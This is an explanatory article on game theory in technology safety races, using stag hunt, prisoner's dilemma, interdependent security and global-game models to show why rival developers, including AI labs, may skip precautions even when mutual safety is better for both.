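# Risk dominance and Pareto efficiency in technology safety races

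## What risk dominance and Pareto efficiency mean in a two-strategy game

Risk dominance and Pareto efficiency are two ways to compare outcomes in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In a game with more than one stable outcome, the risk-dominant outcome is the one that is less risky for players who are unsure what the others will do. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, made risk dominance part of a theory meant to find a single solution for every game.

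In a technology safety race, rival developers of a risky technology, such as advanced artificial intelligence, can each gain speed by skipping precautions. Both developers may be better off if both take precautions than if neither does, but each may still skip them for fear that the other will. Taking precautions together is then Pareto-efficient, while skipping them together is risk-dominant. This conflict can arise with only two developers who each have two possible actions.

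### Payoffs, equilibrium and efficiency

Call the two actions Safe (develop with safety precautions) and Unsafe (skip them to go faster). The developers choose at the same time, and neither can bind the other. Four numbers describe the game if both developers are in the same position:

| Developer's own action | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | a | b |
| Unsafe | c | d |

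Each number is a payoff that measures everything the developer cares about in that outcome, including any harm an accident would do to the developer itself.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives the usual argument for the concept, which is that any other recommendation to rational players would be self-defeating, because a player who knew of it would have a reason to depart from it. Mutual Safe is an equilibrium if a ≥ c, and mutual Unsafe is one if d ≥ b. When both inequalities are strict, a player who departs alone from either equilibrium is worse off.

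A game with both of these strict equilibria, in which the players also prefer mutual Safe (a > d), is called a stag hunt, or assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe the choice as joining the stag hunt or hunting hares, which a player can do alone. Some papers, such as *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), also require c to be at least as large as d, so that a player who goes alone does no worse when the other tries to cooperate than when both go alone.

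The following stag hunt satisfies that condition too. Its payoffs are illustrative, though costly precautions can produce numbers of this kind.

| Developer's own action | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 12 | 4 |
| Unsafe | 11 | 7 |

If the rival chooses Safe, a developer gets 12 from Safe and 11 from Unsafe. If the rival chooses Unsafe, the developer gets 4 from Safe and 7 from Unsafe. The best reply is therefore to match the rival, so mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each developer chooses at random, taking Safe with probability 0.75. Each then expects 10 from either action, so neither has a reason to prefer one.

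Mutual Safe is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives each developer 12, more than the 10 or 7 each would get in the other equilibria. Payoff dominance compares only equilibria, while Pareto efficiency covers every outcome. Mutual Safe is also the only Pareto-efficient outcome here, since the two one-sided outcomes pay 11 to one developer and 4 to the other, both less than 12. The developers therefore have nothing to bargain over, because the same outcome is best for both. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) describes a game as having "common interests" when one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. Every stag hunt as defined above has this property, since a exceeds c and d, and d exceeds b.

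### Three tests for risk dominance

Even if both developers agree on the best outcome, that does not settle which strategy each should choose. A developer that chooses Safe gets 12 or 4, depending on what its rival does, and one that chooses Unsafe gets 11 or 7. Risk dominance is a way of weighing these risks. Harsanyi and Selten imagined players who know that one of two equilibria is the solution but do not yet know which, and who conclude after reflection that one is too risky.

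The simplest test for risk dominance assumes that the rival is equally likely to take either action. Safe then has an expected payoff of (12 + 4)/2 = 8 and Unsafe has (11 + 7)/2 = 9, so mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant. Both sums are divided by two, so comparing a + b with c + d, here 16 with 18, gives the same result. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* uses Harsanyi and Selten's definition, under which an equilibrium is risk-dominant if each player's action in it is a best reply to any belief that gives the other player's equilibrium action a probability of at least one half. In a symmetric game, checking the belief of exactly one half is enough, because further confidence in a match only strengthens the case for matching.

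A developer need not hold a half-and-half belief, of course. Let p be the probability that it assigns to the rival choosing Safe. Safe is the better reply when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Collecting terms gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b), and so

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold. In the worked game it is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to play Safe expects 8.8 from Safe and 9.4 from Unsafe, so Unsafe is the better choice even though it thinks the rival will probably play Safe. At 80%, the expected payoffs are 10.4 and 10.2, so Safe is slightly better.

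The threshold tells us more than whether an equilibrium is risk-dominant, since mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant at a threshold of either 0.51 or 0.99. Game theorists capture this difference with a related concept, p-dominance. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) define it by the probability that a player must place on the others' equilibrium actions before its own equilibrium action becomes a best reply. In the worked game, that probability is 0.75 for mutual Safe and 0.25 for mutual Unsafe.

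According to van Damme, Harsanyi and Selten originally defined the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating unilaterally. A developer that deviates from mutual Safe loses a − c = 12 − 11 = 1, and one that deviates from mutual Unsafe loses d − b = 7 − 4 = 3. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for mutual Safe and 3 × 3 = 9 for mutual Unsafe, so mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant. In symmetric games this definition is equivalent to the half-and-half test, because c + d > a + b can be rearranged as d − b > a − c, and squaring two positive numbers does not change their order.

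Multiplying the losses is useful when the developers differ. Suppose one developer has the same losses as before, 1 at mutual Safe and 3 at mutual Unsafe. The other, perhaps a firm with more to lose from an accident, has losses of 4 and 1. The products are now 4 for mutual Safe and 3 for mutual Unsafe, so mutual Safe is risk-dominant even though the first developer still needs 75% confidence that its rival will choose Safe. The second needs only 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, which is low enough to outweigh the first developer's high threshold. In any game with two strict equilibria, mutual Safe is risk-dominant when the two thresholds add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.95.

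The remaining test compares the equilibria's basins of attraction. An equilibrium's basin is the range of beliefs, or of population shares, from which adjustment over time leads to it. In a large population of developers who meet in random pairs and gradually move towards whichever action has been earning more, Safe earns more if over 75% choose it at the start, and its share rises towards 100%. Below 75%, its share falls towards zero. The basin of mutual Safe is therefore a quarter of the range, and that of mutual Unsafe is three quarters. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) uses this approach, with c + d > a + b as the condition for the second strategy to have the larger basin and a > d as the condition for the first to be Pareto-efficient, and both conditions can hold at once.

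The same comparison works for the separate beliefs of two developers. These beliefs form a point in a square, where each axis is one developer's probability that the other will play Safe. Safe is the best reply for both only in the corner where both probabilities exceed 0.75, which is 1/16 of the area. Unsafe is the best reply for both in 9/16. In the remaining 6/16, Safe is the best reply for one developer and Unsafe for the other, and the outcome depends on how they revise their beliefs.

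*Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* points out that the size of a basin can vary with the rule by which players learn, so the figure of three quarters applies only to simple adjustment towards the better-paying action. A larger basin also does not prove that people end up there. Subjects in laboratory stag hunts choose the efficient action more often when it is risk-dominant, but Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, find that risk dominance neither guarantees that choice nor is required for it.

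### Why a larger shared gain may change nothing

Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance from four axioms, which van Damme sets out for two-player games with two strict equilibria:

- For any two equilibria, either one risk-dominates the other or neither does.
- If the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium risk-dominates.
- Two games with the same best replies have the same risk-dominance relation.
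- Making an equilibrium more attractive to a player, with all other payoffs fixed, cannot count against it.

The third axiom explains how risk dominance and payoff dominance can select different equilibria. Suppose 10 is added to both payoffs that a developer can get when its rival chooses Safe. The worked game becomes a = 22, b = 4, c = 21, d = 7, and mutual Safe is now worth about three times as much as mutual Unsafe. But the developer receives the extra 10 whichever strategy it chooses, so its best replies and the threshold of 0.75 do not change, and mutual Unsafe is still risk-dominant, by 28 to 26. The change raises a − d, which determines payoff dominance, but has no effect on a − c or d − b, which determine risk dominance. A developer may therefore benefit greatly from its rival's precautions and still have little reason to take its own.

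Raising only a, to 15, has a different effect. With the other payoffs as in the original game, a developer loses 4 by leaving mutual Safe and 3 by leaving mutual Unsafe. The threshold falls to 3/7, or about 43%, and mutual Safe is now both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The two standards therefore conflict only in stag hunts where the extra reward for matching a careful rival is smaller than the loss from being the only careful developer.

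Risk dominance also differs from worst-case caution. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) defines a maximin action as the action with the best worst-case payoff. In the game with a = 15, a developer's lowest payoff is 4 under Safe and 7 under Unsafe, so Unsafe is the maximin action even though Safe is risk-dominant. The maximin rule ignores the payoff of 15, which the half-and-half test counts at half weight.

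These equivalences hold for two players, but many races have more. Suppose there are three developers. Safe pays 1 if all three choose it and 0 otherwise, and Unsafe pays 0.3 regardless. A developer that gives each rival an independent one-half chance of choosing Safe expects only 0.25 from Safe, and so prefers Unsafe. Comparing deviation losses favours Safe instead, because each developer would lose 0.7 by leaving the all-Safe equilibrium and 0.3 by leaving the all-Unsafe one. Harsanyi and Selten's definition for larger games, which models step by step how players form their expectations, also favours Safe here. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several such rules and find that they coincide for two players but generally differ for more. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* also gives an example of a risk-dominant strategy with the smaller basin. Anyone who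 calls one outcome of a race among several firms "risk-dominant" therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A different set of payoffs looks much like the worked stag hunt and leads to another kind of problem:

| Developer's own action | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 12 | 2 |
| Unsafe | 13 | 7 |

Both developers still prefer mutual Safe, at 12 each, to mutual Unsafe, at 7 each. But Unsafe now gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does. It yields 13 rather than 12 if the rival plays Safe, and 7 rather than 2 if the rival plays Unsafe. This makes Unsafe the dominant action, so mutual Unsafe is the only Nash equilibrium and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

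With these numbers, Unsafe wins the half-and-half test by 20 to 14. It would also win under any other belief about the rival, because the threshold formula gives 5/(−1 + 5) = 1.25, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Risk dominance is a criterion for choosing between equilibria, and this game has only one, so the test adds nothing to the fact that Unsafe is dominant. The product of deviation losses is misleading here. Leaving mutual Safe gives each player a gain of 1, which counts as a loss of −1, and multiplying the two losses gives a positive number even though mutual Safe is not an equilibrium.

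According to Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt*, individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in a prisoner's dilemma, while the rational choice in a stag hunt depends on what a player expects the other to do. In the worked stag hunt, a developer certain that its rival would take precautions would take them too, and earn 12 instead of 11. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would skip them and earn 13 instead of 12. Better information about a rival can therefore solve the problem in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma unless something also changes the payoffs.

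A small change in one payoff separates the two games. In the stag hunt, as c, the payoff to a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them, rises from 11 towards 12, the threshold rises from 75% towards 100%. Once c passes 12, no belief about the rival justifies Safe. An observer who sees both developers choose Unsafe cannot tell from that alone which game they are playing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except mutual Unsafe, the equilibrium, is Pareto-efficient. Mutual Safe is efficient, but so are the two outcomes in which one developer skips precautions and gets 13 while the other takes them and gets 2, because any alternative would leave the first developer worse off. These payoffs are very unequal and add up to 15, against 24 under mutual Safe, but Pareto efficiency doesn't take totals or fairness into account.

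### Whose safety, and efficient for whom

The game theory terms "safe" and "risky" can mislead when the subject is dangerous technology. In a stag hunt, van Damme and Carlsson call acting alone the "safe" strategy, because its payoff does not depend on what anyone else does, and cooperating the "risky" one. In a technology race, taking precautions lowers the chance of an accident, but it is the strategically risky action because it leaves a developer badly placed if its rival does not take them too.

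Unsafe also carries strategic risk in the worked game. Its payoff falls from 11 to 7 if the rival is careless too, whereas Rousseau's hare hunter gets the same meal whatever the other hunter does. The payoff from Safe varies more, falling from 12 to 4 if the rival is careless. The "risk" in risk dominance is this uncertainty about the rival. It is separate from the chance that the technology fails, which the payoffs already include. It also does not require risk-averse players, since the developers in all these calculations maximise their expected payoff. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate strategic risk with a bet that wins $10,000 if a second person takes a similar bet and loses money if that person declines. They think many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk to the other person.

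The efficiency comparisons so far cover only the two developers. They leave out customers, neighbours and the wider public, who may bear most of the harm from an accident but may also gain from having a useful technology sooner. If the payoff from mutual Unsafe in the worked stag hunt rises from 7 to 13, each developer prefers mutual Unsafe to mutual Safe, 13 to 12. Mutual Unsafe is then Pareto-efficient between them, as well as payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. But suppose the public is counted as a third party that would be much safer under mutual Safe. A move from mutual Unsafe to mutual Safe would help the public and lower each developer's payoff by 1, and a move back would do the reverse. Neither outcome is then a Pareto improvement on the other, however large the harm to the public, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much each party's losses should count.

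## How costly safety separates the efficient outcome from the risk-dominant one

Whether two developers do better by both taking precautions or by both skipping them depends only on a and d, the payoffs when they act alike. Risk dominance also depends on b and c, the payoffs when only one of them is careful. Rearranging a + b > c + d shows how the two comparisons are related. In a stag hunt, mutual Safe is risk-dominant when

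a − d > c − b.

The left side is what each developer gains when both are careful instead of careless. The right side is how much more a careless developer gets than its careful rival. In the worked stag hunt, the gain is 12 − 7 = 5, which is less than the gap of 11 − 4 = 7. Splitting the payoffs into parts helps show where such a gap comes from.

### Building the payoffs from parts

The breakdown below is a constructed example, not an estimate of any real developer's payoffs. It has six parts:

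- v: the base value of developing the technology
- k: the direct cost of precautions
- t: the business that a careful developer loses to a careless, faster rival
- r: the expected accident loss that a developer's carelessness causes to itself
- h: the expected loss that a developer's carelessness causes to its rival
- m: a bonus that each developer gets only if both are careful

The four payoffs are then:

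- a = v − k + m
- b = v − k − t − h
- c = v + t − r
- d = v − r − h

Let v = 10, k = 2, r = 2, h = 1 and m = 4. With t = 3, the payoffs are 12, 4, 11 and 7, as in the worked stag hunt. With t = 5, they are 12, 2, 13 and 7, as in the worked prisoner's dilemma. Only b and c change. The payoffs for mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe stay at 12 and 7 because neither developer takes business from the other when they move at the same speed.

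### What each part does to the two tests

| Part | Effect on a − d (efficiency) | Effect on (a + b) − (c + d) (risk dominance) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of safety, k | −k | −2k |
| Business lost to a faster rival, t | 0 | −2t |
| Own accident risk, r | +r | +2r |
| Harm to the rival, h | +h | 0 |
| Bonus for mutual safety, m | +m | +m |
| Harm to outsiders | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts the cost k twice because it adds two cases, a careful rival and a careless one, and a careful developer incurs k in both. Half the column is the average advantage of Safe over Unsafe when the rival is equally likely to choose either, m/2 − t − (k − r). The efficiency gain a − d is m + h − (k − r). The net private cost of precautions, k − r, therefore has the same weight in both tests, and their values differ by t + h + m/2. In the worked stag hunt, the efficiency gain is 5 and the average advantage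 of Safe is −1, so t + h + m/2 = 3 + 1 + 2 = 6.

The tests therefore disagree over a range of costs. With the other values as in the worked stag hunt, mutual Safe is better for both developers if k is below 7, but Safe does better against a rival equally likely to choose either action only if k is below 1. When precautions cost between 1 and 7, both developers gain if both take them, but a developer unsure of its rival has reason to skip them.

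The lost business t doesn't affect which outcome is better for the two developers together, since one's loss is the other's gain, but a developer deciding alone counts all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. But t need not be positive. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In the model, competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not capture the full benefit. If customers leave careless firms in this way, t is negative and rivalry favours Safe.

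Harm to the rival, h, by contrast, makes mutual Safe more efficient without making it risk-dominant, because a developer's own choice does not affect whether it suffers h. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves a more general result. It separates out the "nonstrategic" part of a game, which is the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what others do, and shows that this part cannot affect the equilibria but can determine whether they are Pareto-efficient. Changing this part alone can make the pure-strategy equilibria of any game coincide with its efficient outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a careless developer helped its rival by 5 instead of harming it by 1, perhaps because its faster work produced findings that the rival could copy. The payoffs would become 12, 8, 13 and 13. Unsafe would still be dominant by the same margins, but mutual Unsafe would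 now be the best outcome for both.

The prospect of a very large catastrophe may therefore have little influence on the race that leads to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence and describes conditions under which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. In the constructed game, the loss affects a developer's choice only to the extent that the choice can change it. That part of the loss belongs in r or m and gives the developer a reason to be careful. Harm to outsiders enters neither test unless something makes the developers bear the loss.

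Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much forces like t and h contribute to a race. In the model, three AI companies choose how much computing power to devote to research during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies compete for a commercial prize, which corresponds to t. Each company also ignores the share of the catastrophe risk from its own speed that falls on its rivals, much as a developer ignores h. In the illustrative calibration, racing companies finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

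Removing the contest first closes over 90% of that gap in risk, but the share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose an assumed level of research. That strength therefore includes whatever the model's other forces don't explain. The calculation shows that something like t could be the larger force, but it doesn't measure the incentives of actual companies.

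### When safety stops being the better reply

Let x = k + t − r be the net cost of being the only careful developer, which pays for precautions and loses business but avoids its own accident risk. A developer that switches alone from mutual Unsafe loses d − b = x, and one that switches alone from mutual Safe loses a − c = m − x. When m is positive, these two losses determine the kind of game.

| Net cost of being careful alone, x | What follows |
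|---|---|
| Below 0 | Safe is dominant |
| Between 0 and m/2 | Stag hunt in which mutual Safe is risk-dominant |
| Between m/2 and m | Stag hunt in which mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant |
| Above m | Unsafe is dominant |

In a stag hunt, the belief threshold is x/m. Because k and r are both 2 in the worked example, x equals t. With m = 4, a developer that would lose 1 in business needs to be only 25% confident that its rival will be careful. If it would lose 3, it needs to be 75% confident, and if it would lose 5, even certainty is not enough.

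The last row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma only while both developers still prefer mutual Safe to mutual Unsafe. Varying k instead shows when this condition holds. With t = 3 and everything else unchanged, the game is a stag hunt in which mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant when k is between 1 and 3, and a prisoner's dilemma when k is between 3 and 7. Above 7, Unsafe is still dominant, but both developers also prefer mutual Unsafe to mutual Safe because precautions are no longer worthwhile for the pair.

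None of these games is a stag hunt without m. If m = 0, a developer that switches alone gains x by leaving mutual Safe and loses x by leaving mutual Unsafe. These cannot both be losses, so one action is at least as good as the other whatever the rival does. Removing the bonus m from the worked stag hunt lowers a from 12 to 8 and leaves b, c and d at 4, 11 and 7. Both developers still prefer mutual Safe to mutual Unsafe, 8 to 7, but the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Costly safety and competition alone can produce a conflict between private and joint interest, but a stag hunt also requires complementarity, which means that precautions are worth more to a developer when its rival takes them too.

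Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, isolate this property differently. They split a symmetric game into three parts, which depend on a player's own action, the other player's action, and whether the two actions match. In the worked stag hunt, the own-action part consists of the average payoffs from Safe and Unsafe, 8 and 9, which risk dominance compares. The matching part adds 1 to each payoff when the developers act alike and subtracts 1 when they differ. That 1 is m/4, and no other part of the constructed example contributes to it.

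### Interdependent security

Complementarity can arise when a firm's precautions protect it against only some of the dangers it faces. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give the example of two airlines that each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening stops a bomb that a passenger checks in with the airline itself, but not one in a bag transferred from the other airline. Suppose a bombing costs an airline 1,000. Without screening, it has a 10% chance of suffering one from its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, it has a 20% chance of suffering one from a transferred bag. Screening costs 95. Each airline's expected costs are then:

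| Airline's own choice | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 95 | 295 |
| Do not screen | 100 | 280 |

The figure of 280 is 100 for the airline's own bags plus 180 for transferred ones. The second amount is not 200 because the model assumes that an airline can suffer the loss only once, so a transferred bomb adds no loss in the 10% of cases where the airline's own luggage has already caused a disaster. For the same reason, screening prevents 100 of expected loss if the other airline screens but only 80 if it does not, and m is the difference of 20.

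When screening costs 95, an airline saves 5 by screening if the other airline also screens, and loses 15 if it doesn't. It is an equilibrium for both to screen and also for neither to screen, but each airline needs to be 75% confident that the other will screen before screening is worthwhile. No screening is therefore risk-dominant, even though mutual screening would leave each airline 185 better off. Most of that gain comes from the other airline's screening, which reduces an unscreened airline's expected cost from 280 to 100. Its own screening then saves only another 5.

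Kunreuther and Heal also work out how the game changes with the cost of screening. Below 80, screening is dominant. Between 80 and 100, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, and the risk-dominant one switches from screening to not screening at 90. Between 100 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma covers a range of costs nine times as wide as the stag hunt.

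The problem can be worse when one failure spreads to everyone. With ten airlines, a bomb still reaches only one plane, and an airline that expects no one else to screen will pay up to about 82 for screening. On a computer network, a hacker who breaks into one machine may be able to reach all the others. With ten computers and the same probabilities, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that an owner who expects no one else to invest will pay only up to about 13 for protection. An owner who expects everyone else to invest will still pay up to 100, so expectations about others affect the decision over a much wider range of costs than they do for airlines.

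The 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie fits the airline model. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) recount in *Interdependent Security* that terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The bag was transferred to a Pan Am feeder flight in Frankfurt and then to flight 103 in London, and staff at both airports assumed that someone had inspected it in Malta.

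A disaster that strikes all developers at once can create a similar bonus, but small independent risks add little complementarity. Suppose each careless developer has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that lowers both developers' payoffs by 100. Each developer's expected loss is 10 if one of them is careless and 19 if both are. Taking precautions reduces a developer's expected loss by 10 if its rival is careful and by 9 if it is not, so m is only 1. If the chance is 50%, the reductions are 50 and 25, and m is 25.

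The bonus is larger if a second careless developer adds no danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that disaster risk depends on whichever firm is ahead and that a disaster ends both firms' profits, so the danger remains if one of two equally advanced firms pauses while the other races on. If the chance of disaster is 10% whether one or both developers are careless, a developer's own precautions reduce its expected loss from disaster by 10 when its rival is careful but don't reduce it when its rival is careless, so the bonus is 10 instead of 1.

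Shared standards can also create complementarity. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening and that its members could refuse bags transferred from airlines that did not comply. An airline that screened would then gain transfer business from careful partners, giving it another reason to screen when they do. The refusals would also protect careful airlines directly, so the rule would do more than raise m.

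One party's precautions can reduce another's need for them. Heal and Kunreuther find that vaccination lacks the airlines' pair of equilibria, in which either everyone takes the precaution or no one does, because a person surrounded by vaccinated people needs a vaccine less. In the constructed game, such an effect makes m negative. If x lies between m and 0, each developer wants to be careful only when the other is careless. Heal and Kunreuther describe a similar incentive in research and development, where a firm that can benefit from another's discoveries has less reason to invest in its own. The same could apply to safety research that a rival is free to copy.

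## Theories of which equilibrium players will reach

A stag hunt has two equilibria in which the developers act alike, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one they will reach. Some game theorists have tried to answer this by asking what rational players would conclude from reasoning about each other. Others have studied populations whose members learn from experience and sometimes make mistakes. In both kinds of theory, players often reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the theories rest on assumptions that may not hold in a race between a few large developers.

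### The argument for the efficient equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their 1988 theory. It therefore selects mutual Safe in the worked stag hunt, where a, b, c and d are 12, 4, 11 and 7, although mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant there. They argued that strategic risk matters only while players are unsure what the others will do. If one equilibrium is better for everyone, rational players can expect each other to choose it, and a developer that is sure its rival will choose Safe takes no risk by choosing Safe too.

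Van Damme and Carlsson describe a similar argument that draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. Two developers who could talk would persuade each other to play Safe, and since both know this, they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. In the worked game, a single developer needs to be more than 75% confident that its rival will play Safe, and their shared preference for that outcome does not by itself justify such confidence. Van Damme and Carlsson add that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for their ranking was questionable.

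Harsanyi later stopped using payoff dominance to select equilibria. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Harsanyi's explanation that an argument by Robert Aumann had convinced him to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion". Under that criterion, the selected equilibrium in the worked stag hunt changes from mutual Safe to mutual Unsafe.

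### Why a promise may carry no information

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, considered players who can talk before they choose but cannot make binding promises. Suppose a developer in the worked stag hunt promises to play Safe. If it intends to keep the promise, it gets 12 when its rival plays Safe and 4 when its rival plays Unsafe, so it gains 8 if the rival believes it and plays Safe. If it intends to break the promise, it gets 11 when its rival plays Safe and 7 otherwise, so it still gains 4. The developer would make the promise either way, so the rival learns nothing from it. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, states Aumann's conclusion strongly: if players are convinced that they should choose the inefficient action, no amount of talk beforehand will change their minds.

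The argument depends on c being larger than d, so that a careless developer prefers a careful rival. In the payoffs built from parts, c − d equals t + h, the business a careless developer takes from a careful rival plus the harm it escapes because that rival is careful. Here that is 3 + 1 = 4. Rousseau's hare hunter, by contrast, gains nothing by sending someone else after the stag. Honest talk is harder to recognise in a technology race than in the original story because competition rewards a developer for persuading its rival to slow down.

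Charness also reports the reply of Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, who saw merit in Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. They call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it. A promise to play Safe is self-committing in the worked game, because a developer whose rival believes it and plays Safe gets 12 by keeping the promise and 11 by breaking it. A developer has reason to keep such promises if developers generally trust them, and to ignore them if others generally do. Charness calls both views internally consistent.

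Farrell thought that the strength of Aumann's argument might depend on whether the speaker talks before or after choosing an action. The argument is compelling if the speaker has already chosen, but less clear if the speaker has yet to decide. By that reasoning, a developer's promise about a project it has not started deserves more trust than its description of one it has nearly finished. In Charness's experiments, when speakers made promises before acting, most speakers kept them and most listeners believed them.

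Two theoretical results that Charness cites show that the effect of communication is sensitive to the assumptions. Andreas Blume found that one-sided talk can reliably lead to the speaker's preferred equilibrium if that equilibrium is not risk-dominated. Mutual Safe does not meet this condition in the worked game. Sjaak Hurkens studied messages that reduce the sender's payoff and concluded that the sender must get its preferred outcome, however small the reduction. Charness suggests that even a slight dislike of lying could have this effect.

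### How private doubts lead to the risk-dominant action

Aumann's argument explains why talk may not change players' beliefs, but not what they believed before talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive these initial beliefs from slight uncertainty about the payoffs. In a global game, the actual game is drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes it with a small private error.

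The uncertain payoff can be the cost of precautions, k, which is 2 in the worked stag hunt. If the other parts keep their values, Safe beats Unsafe by 3 − k when the rival plays Safe and by −1 − k when the rival plays Unsafe. As before, Unsafe is dominant when k is above 3, and mutual Safe is risk-dominant only when k is below 1. Safe is dominant when k is below −1, which would mean that precautions save money.

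Suppose now that neither developer knows the cost k exactly. Each makes a private estimate, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Before they make their estimates, every cost is equally likely, as in Morris and Shin's version of the model in *Global Games* (2000). So each developer treats its own estimate as the expected cost and thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower.

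A developer whose estimate is above 3 plays Unsafe whatever it expects from its rival. If a developer's estimate is exactly 3, there is a one-half chance that its rival's estimate is above 3 and the rival therefore plays Unsafe. Even if the rival played Safe in every other case, the expected advantage of Safe would be 1 − 3 = −2, so Unsafe is better. It is also better for estimates somewhat below 3. With errors of this size, the calculation rules out Safe at every estimate above 2.02.

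Both developers can work this out, so each knows that its rival will play Unsafe at any estimate above 2.02. A developer whose estimate is 2.02 therefore faces at least a one-half chance that its rival will play Unsafe, and again prefers Unsafe. This second round rules out Safe down to 1.54. Further rounds lower the limit to 1.28, then to 1.15, and eventually to 1. The process stops there because a developer with an estimate of 1 who thinks its rival is equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe is indifferent. The same reasoning, starting from estimates below −1, where Safe is dominant, rules out Unsafe up to 1.

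Each developer therefore plays Safe when its estimate is below 1 and Unsafe when it is above. Smaller errors shorten each round's step but leave the limit at 1. When the errors are tiny and the true cost is 2, both developers know the game almost exactly. They know that mutual Safe is an equilibrium and would give them higher payoffs, but they still play Unsafe. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that in games with two players and two actions, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies forces the players to follow risk dominance as the errors vanish.

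At a cost of 2, the elimination that starts from high estimates is enough. It begins with the range above 3, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A remote possibility of a prisoner's dilemma can thus undermine cooperation in a stag hunt, even if nobody thinks that precautions could ever pay for themselves.

Such a remote possibility matters because the developers are uncertain about each other's knowledge. A developer may be sure that k is below 3, and even sure that its rival is sure of this. But each further step, such as what the rival thinks the developer thinks, allows for another error, and after enough steps the possible values of k include 3. Van Damme analyzes a version where the possible payoffs lie on a grid and one player sees the next value up while the other sees the next value down. However fine the grid, the players' only common knowledge is that the game is somewhere in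 the whole range. If both could see the value perfectly, this uncertainty would disappear, and they could switch between actions at any point in the range where both equilibria exist.

More accurate private estimates therefore do not make mutual Safe possible again, but public information can. Morris and Shin give the example of financial markets that react strongly when a central bank states the obvious. Each trader learns little about the economy from the announcement but learns that all the others have heard it. A trusted public estimate of what precautions cost could likewise give developers a common starting point. Both mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe would then be possible.

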